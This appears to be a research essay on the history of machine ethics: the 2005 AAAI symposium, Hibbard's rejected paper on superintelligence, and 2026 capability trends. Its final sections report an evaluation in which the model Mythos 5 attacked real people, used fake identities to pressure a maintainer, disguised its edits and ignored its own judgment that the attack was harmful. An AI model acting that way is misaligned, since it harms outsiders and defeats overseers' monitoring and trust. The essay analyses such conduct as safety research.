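Machine ethicists often brought up science fiction, which is odd if they were so afraid of being associated with it. In 2007 the Andersons mentioned the robot uprising in the 1920 play *R.U.R.*, the murderous computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the enslavement of humanity in *The Matrix*. They also presented machine ethics as more realistic than Joy's proposal to give up dangerous technologies. Their model of an ethical machine was Andrew, the robot hero of an Isaac Asimov story, who behaves better than the people he meets. Allen and colleagues borrowed the phrase "ethical subroutines" from *Star Trek*. They also asked whether Spock, who sacrifices himself because the needs of the many outweigh the needs of the few, is morally superior to the friends who then risk their lives for him.

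Most of these references to fiction were safe. Readers know that HAL is fictional, so an author can mention him without making a claim about real machines. The Andersons used the stories to show that people feared intelligent machines, which supported their argument about public trust whether or not the fear was justified. Citing Omohundro would have been riskier because he claimed that the danger was real.

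The Andersons' discussion of Joy is harder to explain away. He was a well-known computer scientist who meant his warning literally, and they discussed it in a magazine for AI researchers, the people they most needed to convince. If they had been determined to avoid any association with the end of humanity, they would have left him out. But having presented machine ethics as the answer to Joy, they ought to have shown that it would work on the machines he feared, and a program that ranks a doctor's two options does not show this.

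The contents of their anthology are also evidence against a strong form of the reputational explanation. They reprinted Hall's essay, which forecasts machines more intelligent than people, in the opening part of the book, on the nature of machine ethics, alongside Moor's classification of ethical agents. They could easily have put it in the last part, on visions of the future, which contains another piece by Hall. Newcomers who read the book in order would therefore have come across the idea of superhuman machines early on.

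Bold forecasts were acceptable if they came from respectable sources. As evidence that the field was urgent, the Andersons cited a South Korean plan to put a robot in every home by 2010. The forecast was badly wrong, but it came from a government that had recruited more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists to carry out the plan. A machine ethicist who repeated it looked well informed, but might have looked like a crank for repeating Vinge's forecast of superintelligence, even though its range of 2005 to 2030 was much more cautious.

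### Reputation or sincere doubt

The disclaimer is weak evidence that its author feared ridicule, because a researcher who sincerely thought superintelligence remote would have written much the same one. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of sincere doubters would include it in an article like *Why Machine Ethics*, as would 90% of authors who privately took superintelligence seriously but feared for their standing. If a reader initially thinks the two kinds of author equally common, seeing the disclaimer raises the probability that its author was afraid from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%. Any realistic numbers would give a similar result, because both kinds of author have good reason to include the disclaimer.

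Conduct that the two motives would affect differently is more useful evidence. For example, the Andersons put Hall near the front of their book. Perhaps six in ten editors with no fear for their reputation would have done this, but only two in ten frightened ones. If so, the same calculation lowers the chance that the Andersons were frightened from 50% to 25%. Wallach was no bolder when he spoke to the Terasem futurists, who would have welcomed boldness, which also suggests that fear was not holding him back. Allen's skepticism about the singularity looks sincere too, because he gave scientific reasons for it that went well beyond what he needed to avoid ridicule.

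Other evidence favors the reputational motive. Dancy, who had no stake in the field, speculated more freely than Allen did. The mathematician Jack Schwartz, whom Nilsson called a sometime critic of AI, had done the same in 1987. He wrote that if people could create artificial intelligences, there was little reason to doubt that the first successes could lead swiftly to superintelligences. Readers were unlikely to mistake a critic of AI for an enthusiast. If sincere doubt were the whole explanation, one would expect such outsiders to be at least as cautious as people in the field.

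Concern for reputation and sincere doubt are also hard to separate because each strengthens the other. AI researchers laughed at forecasts of human-level AI partly because earlier forecasts had failed, which is a fair reason to doubt new ones. This ridicule left fewer respected people willing to defend the idea, and a newcomer could reasonably take their silence as evidence that the idea was weak. The newcomer would then sincerely doubt it without ever having been afraid to defend it.

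By 2021, an ethicist could talk about superintelligence without much embarrassment. In the 2021 discussion, Gounaris and Kosteletos asked the Andersons about getting machines to adopt human values, a problem they credited to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others. Susan Leigh Anderson replied that people should not build all human values into machines, since humans often behave unethically, and that machines should respect the rights of the people they serve. She didn't say how anyone could make a very powerful machine do so. If fear of ridicule alone had kept her from the subject in the 2000s, she would probably have had more to say about it in 2021.

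Fear of ridicule probably had the most influence on people who had no firm opinion. Yudkowsky believed in superintelligence strongly enough to put up with being laughed at, and Bringsjord, a skeptic, had no such belief to hide. But Allen, Wallach and Smit wrote in 2006 that they did not know whether the barriers to AI were real. Authors in that position had no strong reason to write about superintelligence, so even a small risk of looking foolish could have made them leave it out.

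## The 2005 AAAI symposium and what it selected

Authors with no firm opinion about which questions matter in a new field often adopt the ones discussed at its first meetings. In machine ethics, the most important early meeting was the symposium that the Andersons and Chris Armen chaired in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2005. Anderson and Anderson described it in the author note to *Robot Be Good* as the first international symposium on the subject. Smit's workshop in Baden-Baden came earlier, but the main American association of AI researchers backed the Arlington meeting, and its contributors went on to write much of the field's early literature. The science journalist Mitchell Waldrop had already used the name "machine ethics" in *AI Magazine* in 1987.

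### How a AAAI fall symposium worked

Each fall, AAAI holds several small symposia at the same time in one hotel. Researchers propose the topics and run the meetings. The 2005 series had eight symposia, on subjects ranging from the semantic web to software that can explain itself. In its call for proposals for 2017, AAAI listed "speculative work" and building new communities for emerging disciplines among the series' purposes. Elsewhere, AAAI says that a symposium usually draws 40 to 75 people, that each person attends only one, and that the format allows far more time for discussion than a one-day workshop.

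The organizers of these meetings chose papers quickly. According to RobotCub's *AAAI 2005 Fall Symposium*, a call for papers for a parallel meeting on robots that anticipate events, authors could submit a position paper, a statement of interest or an illustration of work in progress. Submissions were due May 2, and the organizers promised decisions by May 23. The eldercare organizers followed AAAI's schedule for authors and took a month, from June 1 to July 1. Journal reviewers usually take much longer. AAAI then printed the papers from many of the symposia as technical reports, which are closer to collections of working papers than to journal issues.

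In principle, the symposium was a good place to argue about superintelligence, since the format welcomed speculation and didn't demand finished results. But it also gave the chairs a lot of influence. In an established field, an author rejected by one conference can try another. Machine ethics had hardly any others in 2005, so three chairs and their reviewers decided whose papers newcomers would find in the first AAAI volume on the subject. They also decided which authors would get to know one another over a long weekend and so come to mind when somebody needed magazine articles. Such meetings still lead to further publications. AIhub's *AAAI 2021 Spring Symposium on Implementing AI Ethics* (2021) ends by telling readers to look for a report in AAAI's magazine and a special issue.

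### What the organizers wanted and what they got

For the symposium, the Andersons and Armen drew the contrast with computer ethics that the Andersons later repeated in their anthology. They wanted to add an ethical dimension to "at least some machines", and defined machine ethics as concerned with how machines behave toward users and other machines. They suggested that the idea of autonomous machines without ethics might underlie all fear of machine intelligence. They hoped the participants would agree on common goals and on the research needed to reach them.

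This definition can include superintelligence, because a machine that turned a city into a paperclip factory would be harming the inhabitants through its behavior. It applies less easily to questions about who owns the machines and what happens to the people they put out of work.

Michael Anderson later described the project's original purpose more narrowly, telling the interviewers in Anderson and colleagues that he and his wife wanted evidence for three claims: that machines can behave in ethically worrying ways without being fully developed, that a computer can represent and compute ethics, and that ethical principles can guide what a machine does. A small working program can support all three claims, but a paper about superintelligence supports none of them.

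The technical report contains 19 papers and a preface, according to AAAI's list of contents. Six of the papers describe programs or designs. The Andersons and Armen presented a utilitarian program and one built on Ross's duties, and Konstantine Arkoudas, Bringsjord and Bello presented their proofs in deontic logic. Guarini used a neural network, Rzepka and Araki used statistics from the web, and McLaren drew lessons from two programs that model ethical reasoning. The sixth paper described a household robot that used decision theory.

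Five more papers are about what kinds of ethical machine are possible and which ethics to give them. Moor classified ethical agents, Susan Leigh Anderson examined Asimov's laws, Thomas Powers discussed machines that follow duties, Christopher Grau asked whether robots should be utilitarians, and Wallach, Allen and Smit compared top-down and bottom-up design. Most of the rest concern the moral or legal standing of machines, or technology's role in human morality. Some of the papers go well beyond the near term. Bringsjord later praised Torrance and Moor for the quality of their thinking in Arlington, which supposed that robots of human ability would eventually arrive. But no title on the list concerns the goals of a machine more capable than people.

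Cloos (2005) came closest to raising the problem in *The Utilibot Project*. He designed a household robot that would mop the floor, make tea and clean the kitchen counter without causing an accident, and would call for help if its owner had a stroke. He rejected the "laissez-faire" view that robots will become safe on their own as they improve. He pointed out that some roboticists were already giving robots simulated anger, and that a robot that learns by imitation might pick up threatening behavior in a violent home.

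The Utilibot uses two Bayesian networks, which are maps of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. One estimates the owner's health and the other estimates the hazards in the house. The robot scores possible outcomes by the owner's vital signs, from −1,000 for death to +1,000 for ideal readings. A temperature of 104°F, for example, might score −800. The robot then works out which sequence of decisions has the highest expected score.

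Suppose a more capable version could also lock the front door. If its owner goes mountain climbing, she has a 1% chance of dying and will otherwise have ideal vital signs, so the expected score is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = 980. If she stays at home, the risk is 0.01% and the expected score is 999.8. The robot would therefore lock her in. Cloos's robot can't do this because he gave it only a few chores and emergency procedures. He also planned to add pleasure and pain in the second version and something closer to happiness in the third. Climbing would then score better, but he did not consider what else a stronger robot might do to raise its score.

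### Bringsjord's answer to Joy

Bringsjord devoted a keynote lecture in Arlington to the danger of superhuman machines. He was answering the famous article in which Joy recalled overhearing a conversation between Kurzweil and the philosopher John Searle. Joy had always thought of sentient robots as science fiction, and it shook him to hear someone he respected argue that they might come soon.

Joy had quoted a long passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Kaczynski supposes that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, and he considers two cases. In the first, people let the machines make all the decisions. This could happen without a deliberate handover of power, if people drifted into depending on the machines until switching them off "would amount to suicide". In the second, a tiny elite keeps control of the machines, no longer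 needs anyone else's labor, and can do what it likes with the rest of humanity.

Bringsjord called this argument fallacious. He also objected that Joy, like Moravec, assumed a human being is software that could in principle move from one body to another. He concluded that the future might well be dark, but that Joy's reasoning did not show that it would be. He thought people should worry about what some people may do with robots, not about the robots themselves.

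In the version he later published, Bringsjord added an argument against the theory that the mind works by computation, though he said his case against Joy did not depend on it. He argued that if the theory were true, the world's best scientists should succeed in building machines with human cognitive powers within some number of years of starting, which he dated to 1950. They had not succeeded, so at some point one should conclude that the theory was false. Bringsjord thought 50 years was long enough, especially as nobody had built a machine that could converse as well as a sharp toddler. None of the believers he had asked had ever told him how many years of failure would change their minds.

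It was a fair question to ask them, but 50 years was an arbitrary answer. A theory about what minds are does not imply how fast engineers will work, and the computers available for most of that time may have been far weaker than a brain. Machines have since become much better at conversation than any toddler. The argument also does not address Bostrom's worry, since a machine could plan well enough to fill the earth with paperclip factories without having a mind like a person's.

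Bringsjord thus denied that the danger was real, while most of his colleagues only set it aside. Although he considered it seriously, the participants heard about it from a skeptic.

### The paper the organizers turned down

Hibbard disagreed with Joy for a different reason. He thought the danger was real but that Joy's remedy, giving up the technology, would fail. The benefits would be too tempting, and a ban would become easier to evade as technology advanced. He preferred to develop superintelligent machines under regulation, partly because they would be good at detecting illegal ones.

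Hibbard's paper begins with Thomas Hobbes, who held that self-interested people make peace through a social contract. Hibbard argued that this contract once gave rulers and subjects different rights and has slowly moved toward equality, both because people are roughly equal in intelligence and because they have evolved social feelings and a talent for noticing when they are being cheated. Machines far more intelligent than people would remove the first reason. He wrote that a person can know about 200 others well, whereas a machine might know everybody in the world, which would give it great power to predict and manipulate economies and elections. Machines would also do every job better and more cheaply, so everyone could be unemployed when there was enough wealth to make everyone rich.

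Hibbard wanted designers to give such machines one overriding value, the long-term life satisfaction of all human beings. Following Rawls, he wanted them to attend first to the least happy. He worried that a machine might take resources people need in order to improve its own predictions, so he proposed that it add computing power only when it expected a net gain in human happiness. (Two years later, Omohundro made machines' tendency to acquire resources central to his argument.) A machine might also kill people whose misery it could not cure. To prevent this, Hibbard suggested that it keep counting people after their deaths, at the lowest possible level of happiness.

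The last proposal conflicts with the rule about helping the least happy. On a happiness scale from −10 to 10, the first person to die counts as −10 forever. The machine can then do nothing to raise the lowest score, so the rule gives it no reason to help anyone still alive. Hibbard noticed that inconsolable people could distort his rule and wrote that "this should be avoided", but he did not say how. One repair is to have the machine compare the next unhappiest person whenever two options tie. Three days of discussion with moral philosophers might well have revealed both the flaw and the repair.

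Hibbard thought the stakes were so high that politics would have to settle what machines should value. He called for a public movement like those for consumer safety and the environment, public money to help regulated projects outcompete outlaw ones, and international treaties. He connected this to the dispute at the time over American pensions. The Social Security trustees forecast 75 years ahead and expected productivity growth to fall from 2.8% a year to 1.6% by 2013 and stay there, while Moravec expected machines to raise productivity so much that the retirement age could eventually fall to birth. Hibbard wondered why nobody in the pensions debate mentioned intelligent machines. Perhaps politicians feared ridicule for raising "a science fiction issue in a serious context", or perhaps they did not know such machines were possible, or did not believe it. These are also competing explanations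 for why machine ethicists set aside superintelligence.

### The review and Hibbard's replies

The organizers rejected the paper but offered Hibbard a poster and a short abstract, as he reports in *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*. He put the review online with his replies.

The reviewer complained that the sections on mind and ethics squeezed too much material into too little space and contained many errors or oversimplifications, and asked whether all of it was necessary. Hibbard answered that the reviewer had not identified a single error, and that in so new a field authors had to spell out their assumptions. The reviewer then listed claims in the rest of the paper that seemed false or questionable. These were the main ones:

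| Hibbard's claim | The reviewer's objection | Hibbard's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ultimate source of power | "Surely false" | Humans dominate other species through intelligence, and weapons, organization and persuasion are products of it |
| Human society tends toward equality | Hard to square with the claim that people are self-interested | Slavery has ended in most places, and Hobbes explains why self-interested people cooperate |
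| People are roughly equal in intelligence | Questionable | They are, compared with the machines to come |
| Intelligent machines will value everyone's happiness | Why would they? | This is an instruction to designers and not a prediction |
| Politics must settle what machines value | Few ethicists would settle a dispute by voting | Democracies settle high-stakes questions politically, and ethicists inform the process |
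| People broadly agree on regulating automatic weapons | The gun lobby blocks such regulation | American law regulates them strictly, and the reviewer may be thinking of semi-automatic weapons |

Hibbard had the stronger argument in several of these exchanges. On voting, for instance, the reviewer confused which answer is right with who should decide. The reviewer's mistake about happiness was partly excusable. Hibbard first wrote that machines' values *should* serve human well-being, but a little later wrote that machines "will value everyone's happiness", which a hurried reader could easily take for a forecast.

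One of the reviewer's objections concerned a central premise of the subject, that intelligence is an important source of power. If it is not, there is much less reason to worry about a machine that is more intelligent than people. The reviewer did not call superintelligence science fiction, too remote to discuss, or a topic for another meeting.

### What a single review can prove

Hibbard published the review because he thought it was a bad one, but nobody has published the reviews of the accepted papers, so it is hard to tell whether the reviewers were tougher on superintelligence than on care robots. The accepted papers had faults too. Rzepka and Araki printed their formula upside down, and Cloos covered the robot that would pursue "happiness" in a single short paragraph. But a reviewer with a few weeks to judge many submissions can easily miss an error in a formula, while sweeping claims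 about history and power stand out. Hibbard probably wasn't rejected for lack of academic standing, since he worked at a university and Cloos, whose paper was accepted, listed no institution.

Hibbard's *Rebuttal* also mentions a second rejected paper, on the practical problems that intelligent machines will pose for society, and describes its author only as a well-known writer on AI ethics. Two rejections suggest a pattern more strongly than one does, but how much more depends on how many papers the organizers rejected. If they accepted 19 out of 25, the chance that two papers picked at random would both be rejected is only 5%. If they accepted 19 out of 60, the chance is 46%, and the two rejections would be very weak evidence of a pattern.

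The organizers also had a reason unrelated to superintelligence. Hibbard gave unemployment approaching 100% as an example of a missing topic, but this hardly fits a definition of machine ethics as the study of how machines behave toward their users. An organizer could have applied that definition in good faith and rejected half of Hibbard's paper, though the other half, on what such machines should value, fits the definition very well.

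AAAI had accepted a paper by Hibbard a year earlier. Its October 2004 symposia, covered in *Reports on the 2004 AAAI Fall Symposia* (Cassimatis, Luke and colleagues, 2005), included one on achieving human-level intelligence. That symposium's technical report includes Hibbard's three-page paper on reinforcement learning and a paper that Bringsjord co-wrote. In his paper, Hibbard proposed machines that value human happiness. One set of learning processes would keep updating the machine's ability to recognize people and tell whether they are happy, guided by the people it already recognizes. Another set would learn how to act, with human happiness as the reward.

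So AAAI's meetings were not closed to the subject. The two cases differ somewhat, though, because people at a symposium on building human-level AI would not have found the premise strange, and Hibbard was offering them a short technical paper with no political program. The comparison suggests that any filtering came from the chairs and reviewers of each symposium.

Even people who took superintelligence seriously disliked Hibbard's proposal. Yudkowsky (June 2006) told him in *Two draft papers* that it would destroy the world if anyone managed to carry it out. He warned that a machine that had learned from examples to value smiles might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. Hibbard called this absurd, arguing that a superintelligence would recognize human happiness better than any human could. He had already dismissed a similar objection about smiling dolls in the paper he sent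 to Arlington.

Yudkowsky replied that nobody would be fooling the machine. It would pursue the values it had acquired in training, which might differ from the ones its designers intended. Early on, the machine would be too weak to make molecular faces, so its trainers would never get the chance to teach it that they didn't count as smiles. Once it could make them, it would be too late to correct it. This objection is stronger than any in the review, and a reviewer who had raised it could have rejected the paper on its merits.

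### From Arlington to the anthology

The special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* came out eight months after the symposium. At least four of its articles were by people with papers in the symposium's technical report: Moor, the Andersons with Armen, Bringsjord with Arkoudas and Bello, and Allen with two colleagues. Allen and his colleagues had spoken in Arlington about methods of design, but their new article, *Why Machine Ethics*, defended the whole field to engineers.

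Moor revised his paper and added the word "difficulty" to its title. *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (Moor, 2006) names three difficulties: the lack of an agreed ethical theory, the limits of machine learning, and the trouble of giving a machine enough common sense to recognize harm. All three would be at least as serious for a superintelligence. Moor also merged two of the categories of ethical agent he had presented in Arlington. The Andersons guessed that he did so because people dispute whether a machine made by humans can ever be truly autonomous.

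That guess appears in the Andersons' own report on the symposium, published in a philosophy journal in 2007. They presented the meeting as an effort to clarify what the new field was and to compare ways of reaching its ultimate goal, an ethical machine. Their references include eight papers from the technical report, but neither Cloos's robot paper nor Bringsjord's answer to Joy. They may not have ignored either, since they also discussed Torrance's paper without listing it. But a philosopher who followed up the references would have found logic, duties, neural networks and Asimov, and nothing on whether superhuman machines are dangerous.

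Machine ethicists nevertheless continued to respond to Joy's warning. Bringsjord and his co-authors used it to introduce their method of proof in the special issue, and Anderson and Anderson presented their program as an answer to it in *AI Magazine*. Bringsjord's lecture became an article in the journal *AI & Society*. Susan Leigh Anderson's paper on Asimov appeared in the same volume, and she returned to the subject in a chapter of the 2011 anthology. Hibbard posted a version of his paper, dated July 2005, on his own website, where machine ethicists would have had to know to look for it.

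In 2011 the Andersons still held the general idea of the field that they had announced for the Arlington symposium. They wrote in the introduction to their anthology that people want to be able to trust autonomous machines to make correct ethical decisions, and must therefore create an ethic for them. But the anthology also included Hall and Dietrich, who had no papers in the 2005 technical report and who wrote about machines superior to people. Both expected such machines to turn out well if people built them with care, and neither shared Hibbard's view that governments would have to regulate the machines' goals.

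## How the near-term choice looks after two decades

By late 2026, twenty-one years after the Arlington symposium, people increasingly left AI models to carry out long tasks unsupervised. These models had little in common with the ones machine ethicists had planned for. The founders' choice may still have been sensible given the evidence they had. It also had benefits, some of which are easy to overlook now.

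### What the choice gained

Researchers could not have tested Omohundro's predictions on any machine of the 2000s. MedEthEx could only rank two actions, so it could not have misled a doctor in pursuit of a goal. A researcher who wanted to run experiments as well as make arguments had to study near-term systems.

The field also won academic standing, though colleagues had once treated the subject as a joke. One example is Thomas Powers, who had a paper on machines that follow duties in the 2005 technical report, though his career can't show how everyone else fared. According to Powers's *Curriculum Vitae*, his next paper on the subject appeared in the 2006 special issue, then in the Andersons' anthology and a 2016 collection that Wallach co-edited. He became a subject editor of the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, advised on a DARPA project called ASIMOV, and is now among the key personnel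 of a $21.5 million NSF institute on cooperation between people and AI.

Since 2008, Powers has also sat on the ethics advisory board of the Lifeboat Foundation, which published Hall's chapter. This evidently did not ruin his career, so the founders may have overestimated the professional risk of associating with futurists. However, sitting on a board is less conspicuous than writing about superintelligence.

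The founders of machine ethics correctly warned that machines of modest ability could hurt people. A driverless car killed someone in Arizona, and Susan Leigh Anderson said in work by Anderson and colleagues that the death was a large part of why the public resisted such cars. She and Michael Anderson had long held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions on their own, because these are controversial. But by 2021 she thought driverless cars were an exception. She argued that everyone agrees causing the least harm is a central concern, and that cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do because they are never tired or distracted.

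She suggested winning the public over by asking people what a car should do when someone may die, and adopting the majority's view. She thought this was consistent with her old position, since humans would still make the decisions by giving the cars their rules. That is true of a car that follows written rules, but if a car learns to drive from examples, nobody has written down the decision it makes when a child runs into the road.

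### Where the new abilities came from

Machine ethicists had expected engineers to build each ability by hand, one domain at a time. Instead, companies trained large neural networks on data and rewarded them for getting things right. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the answer. In 2005, Hibbard called reinforcement learning the essence of intelligence, and on this point he was closer to the truth than the people who rejected his paper.

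The abilities also grew fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures them by a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest doubling time as about 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers.

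The horizon grows a little more than threefold a year at the older rate and tenfold at the newer one. This is a problem for the plan to work out the ethics of each level of machine once it is reached. The growth has been fairly steady, so researchers can see it happening, as the plan requires. But if a philosopher studies this year's machines and a journal takes a year to print the article, then at the newer rate its readers will be using machines with ten times the horizon.

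The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler varied the assumptions about how long people take to do each task, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But if the human times are systematically wrong, the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon estimated at 27 hours could be 12 or 62.

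Ordinary work is also messier than METR's tasks. The commentator Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared a horizon projected from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. The projection was 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate, which implies that OpenAI's figure was about 12 minutes. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six leading models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

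AI models' judgment has lagged behind too. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, although the newest models came closer. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So far machines have learned to do long technical tasks well before learning to do philosophy well, which is the wrong order for Good's idea of leaving the philosophical problems to them.

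Machines have also begun to help build better machines, the first step in Good's argument. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) reported METR's estimate that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not have been surprising. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI systems able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. Outsiders can't properly check METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

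### Right answers and wrong conduct

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, asked several of them to break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs with such actions out of the model's 43.

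In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that the deception was a by-product of trying to complete the task. In some runs a faulty prompt made the puzzle look impossible to solve by permitted means, but the model also misbehaved when it had the instructions it needed. As Omohundro had argued, a system can do harm while pursuing a harmless goal, without any evolved greed or hostility. However, the case does not cleanly test his view against Dietrich's, because a model trained on human writing may have learned deception from people.

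During the attack, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. If it was mistaken about this, the attack might have reflected a factual error rather than bad ethics. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this possibility at AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. On a long task, a model periodically replaces its record of the work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They had the model continue from each version while another program simulated the internet. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would harm a real person and whether the attack was allowed.

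After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but even with all 16 additions it continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section that read "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they answered, when asked, that an attack would cause harm. For three of the six, the gap between answers and actions nearly disappeared when the question was whether the maintainer was real, so the result depends partly on how the question is worded.

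Mythos 5 gave the right answer but did the opposite. This bears out Yampolskiy and Fox's objection to the moral Turing test, which would not have caught the problem.

The Andersons' design is better in one respect. In their robots the ethical principle selects the action, so a robot can't state the principle and then ignore it. Susan Leigh Anderson added in 2021 that a machine should apply its principle to every action, however trivial, so that it never has to decide whether a situation is an ethical one. By contrast, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs AISI studied, depending on the model, contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

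The explicit order not to attack also worked much better than the evidence about the maintainer. But a machine that disobeys a plain order about one time in eight is not safe, and even a machine that always obeyed a rule against attacking outsiders could still attack them if it classified them as part of the exercise. Mythos 5 often did this on weak evidence. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. Bringsjord's theorem prover could have made the same kind of mistake by validly deriving a permission from a false premise.

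The Andersons had also wanted machines to justify their conduct. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 reasoned its way to whatever conclusion let it finish the task, and that its training had favored this. A justification reached this way can mislead the people who check it. Anthropic found that its monitoring would probably have missed the model's behavior in a similar incident, because the faulty reasoning made the actions look acceptable.

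This evidence comes entirely from cybersecurity puzzles, and a model's written reasoning may not show what drives its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues also could not tell whether newer Anthropic models, which attack less often, behave better or are only better at recognizing when their ethics are being tested. That uncertainty is a serious problem for any plan to correct each generation of machines before building the next.

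However, some of the assumptions Shulman and colleagues had identified still held. Mythos 5 had limited abilities and worked in human society, so it needed a person to accept its code, and the person refused. AISI stopped every run within an hour of its security alert.

AISI warned that the margin was narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than on a barrier that would reliably stop a more capable model. A second experiment, with 100 simulated scenarios, supports the warning. Six of eight models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to outsiders. When Mythos 5 and two of the others stopped short, the main stated reason was a practical obstacle rather than the harm they would do. A more capable model with the same values would get past more of those obstacles.

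### What an earlier start could have offered

The writers who took superintelligence seriously in the 2000s did not foresee machines like Mythos 5 in much detail either. In his argument about stable goals, Bostrom assumed an explicit top goal, but a network that learns its behavior in training need not have one. Allen and Wallach were right to ask what engineers would have to achieve before anyone could use a stable goal system. If the Andersons had spent the decade proving theorems about such systems, much of that work might have been of little use.

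Other work would have lasted better. Without knowing how a machine would work inside, Yudkowsky could still warn Hibbard that it might learn the wrong values in training. Yampolskiy and Fox could see the weakness of the moral Turing test without an advanced machine. A philosopher could have pointed it out in 2000, when the test appeared, and then spent some years on how to examine a machine's conduct as well as its opinions.

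A body of work on machines that give good moral answers but behave badly would have been useful to evaluators. AISI (2026) uses *alignment* to mean whether a model reliably acts as intended, including by respecting the limits it has been given. AISI had not told the models to avoid manipulating people, because it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told. Such work might have made this clearer, if evaluators had read it.

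Work on superintelligence would have required only a few people, so the Andersons could still have built MedEthEx and Arkin could still have worked for the Army. The near-term focus was a problem less because of what machine ethicists studied than because nearly all of them chose it.

### How the founders and their field responded

In the 2021 discussion, Michael Anderson was wary of *deep learning*, the training of large neural networks on data. He complained that such systems arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data", and he could not see how anyone would guarantee that they behave ethically. He thought people were unlikely to accept them without that guarantee. He was right about the guarantee, but people use such systems without one.

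He also thought deep learning had little to offer ethics, because it needs a lot of data and ethics has very little. In easy cases, the main obstacle turned out to be getting models to act ethically, not a lack of data. The models in AISI's experiments could already identify attacking a stranger as wrong. He may have been closer to the truth about hard cases, given how models did at scoring philosophical arguments.

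General-purpose models do not fit Susan Leigh Anderson's picture of machines that each work in a particular domain. When a model writes software, researches a stranger and invents false identities in one task, there is no obvious domain in which ethicists could collect agreed cases. Anderson also repeated a version of Dietrich's argument, warning that AI built on a human model, with human self-centeredness, could become a "super weapon" if anyone could use it. She considered AI neutral in itself and thought the danger depended on how people developed and used it.

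Michael Anderson took the possibility of superintelligence more seriously. He warned about having "little say" and wanted people to think about such machines in advance. The AISI case suggests that thinking in advance may not be enough. Anthropic had trained Mythos 5 to behave well, and its evaluators assumed the training would carry over to a long and difficult task, but they had less say over its conduct than they expected.

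Machine ethicists still meet, and in 2026 Powers served on the program committee of a AAAI workshop in Singapore called "Machine Ethics: from formal methods to emergent machine ethics". Formal methods are mathematical techniques such as Bringsjord's proofs. "Emergent" presumably refers to ethics that develops as machines learn or interact, much like what Wallach and Allen called bottom-up. Powers is also on the committee for a workshop at AAAI's 2027 conference with "Emergent Ethics and Infrastructure for Human–AI Co-existence" in its title. It is hard to judge a workshop's papers from its title, but the paper Hibbard sent to Arlington would have suited this second workshop.
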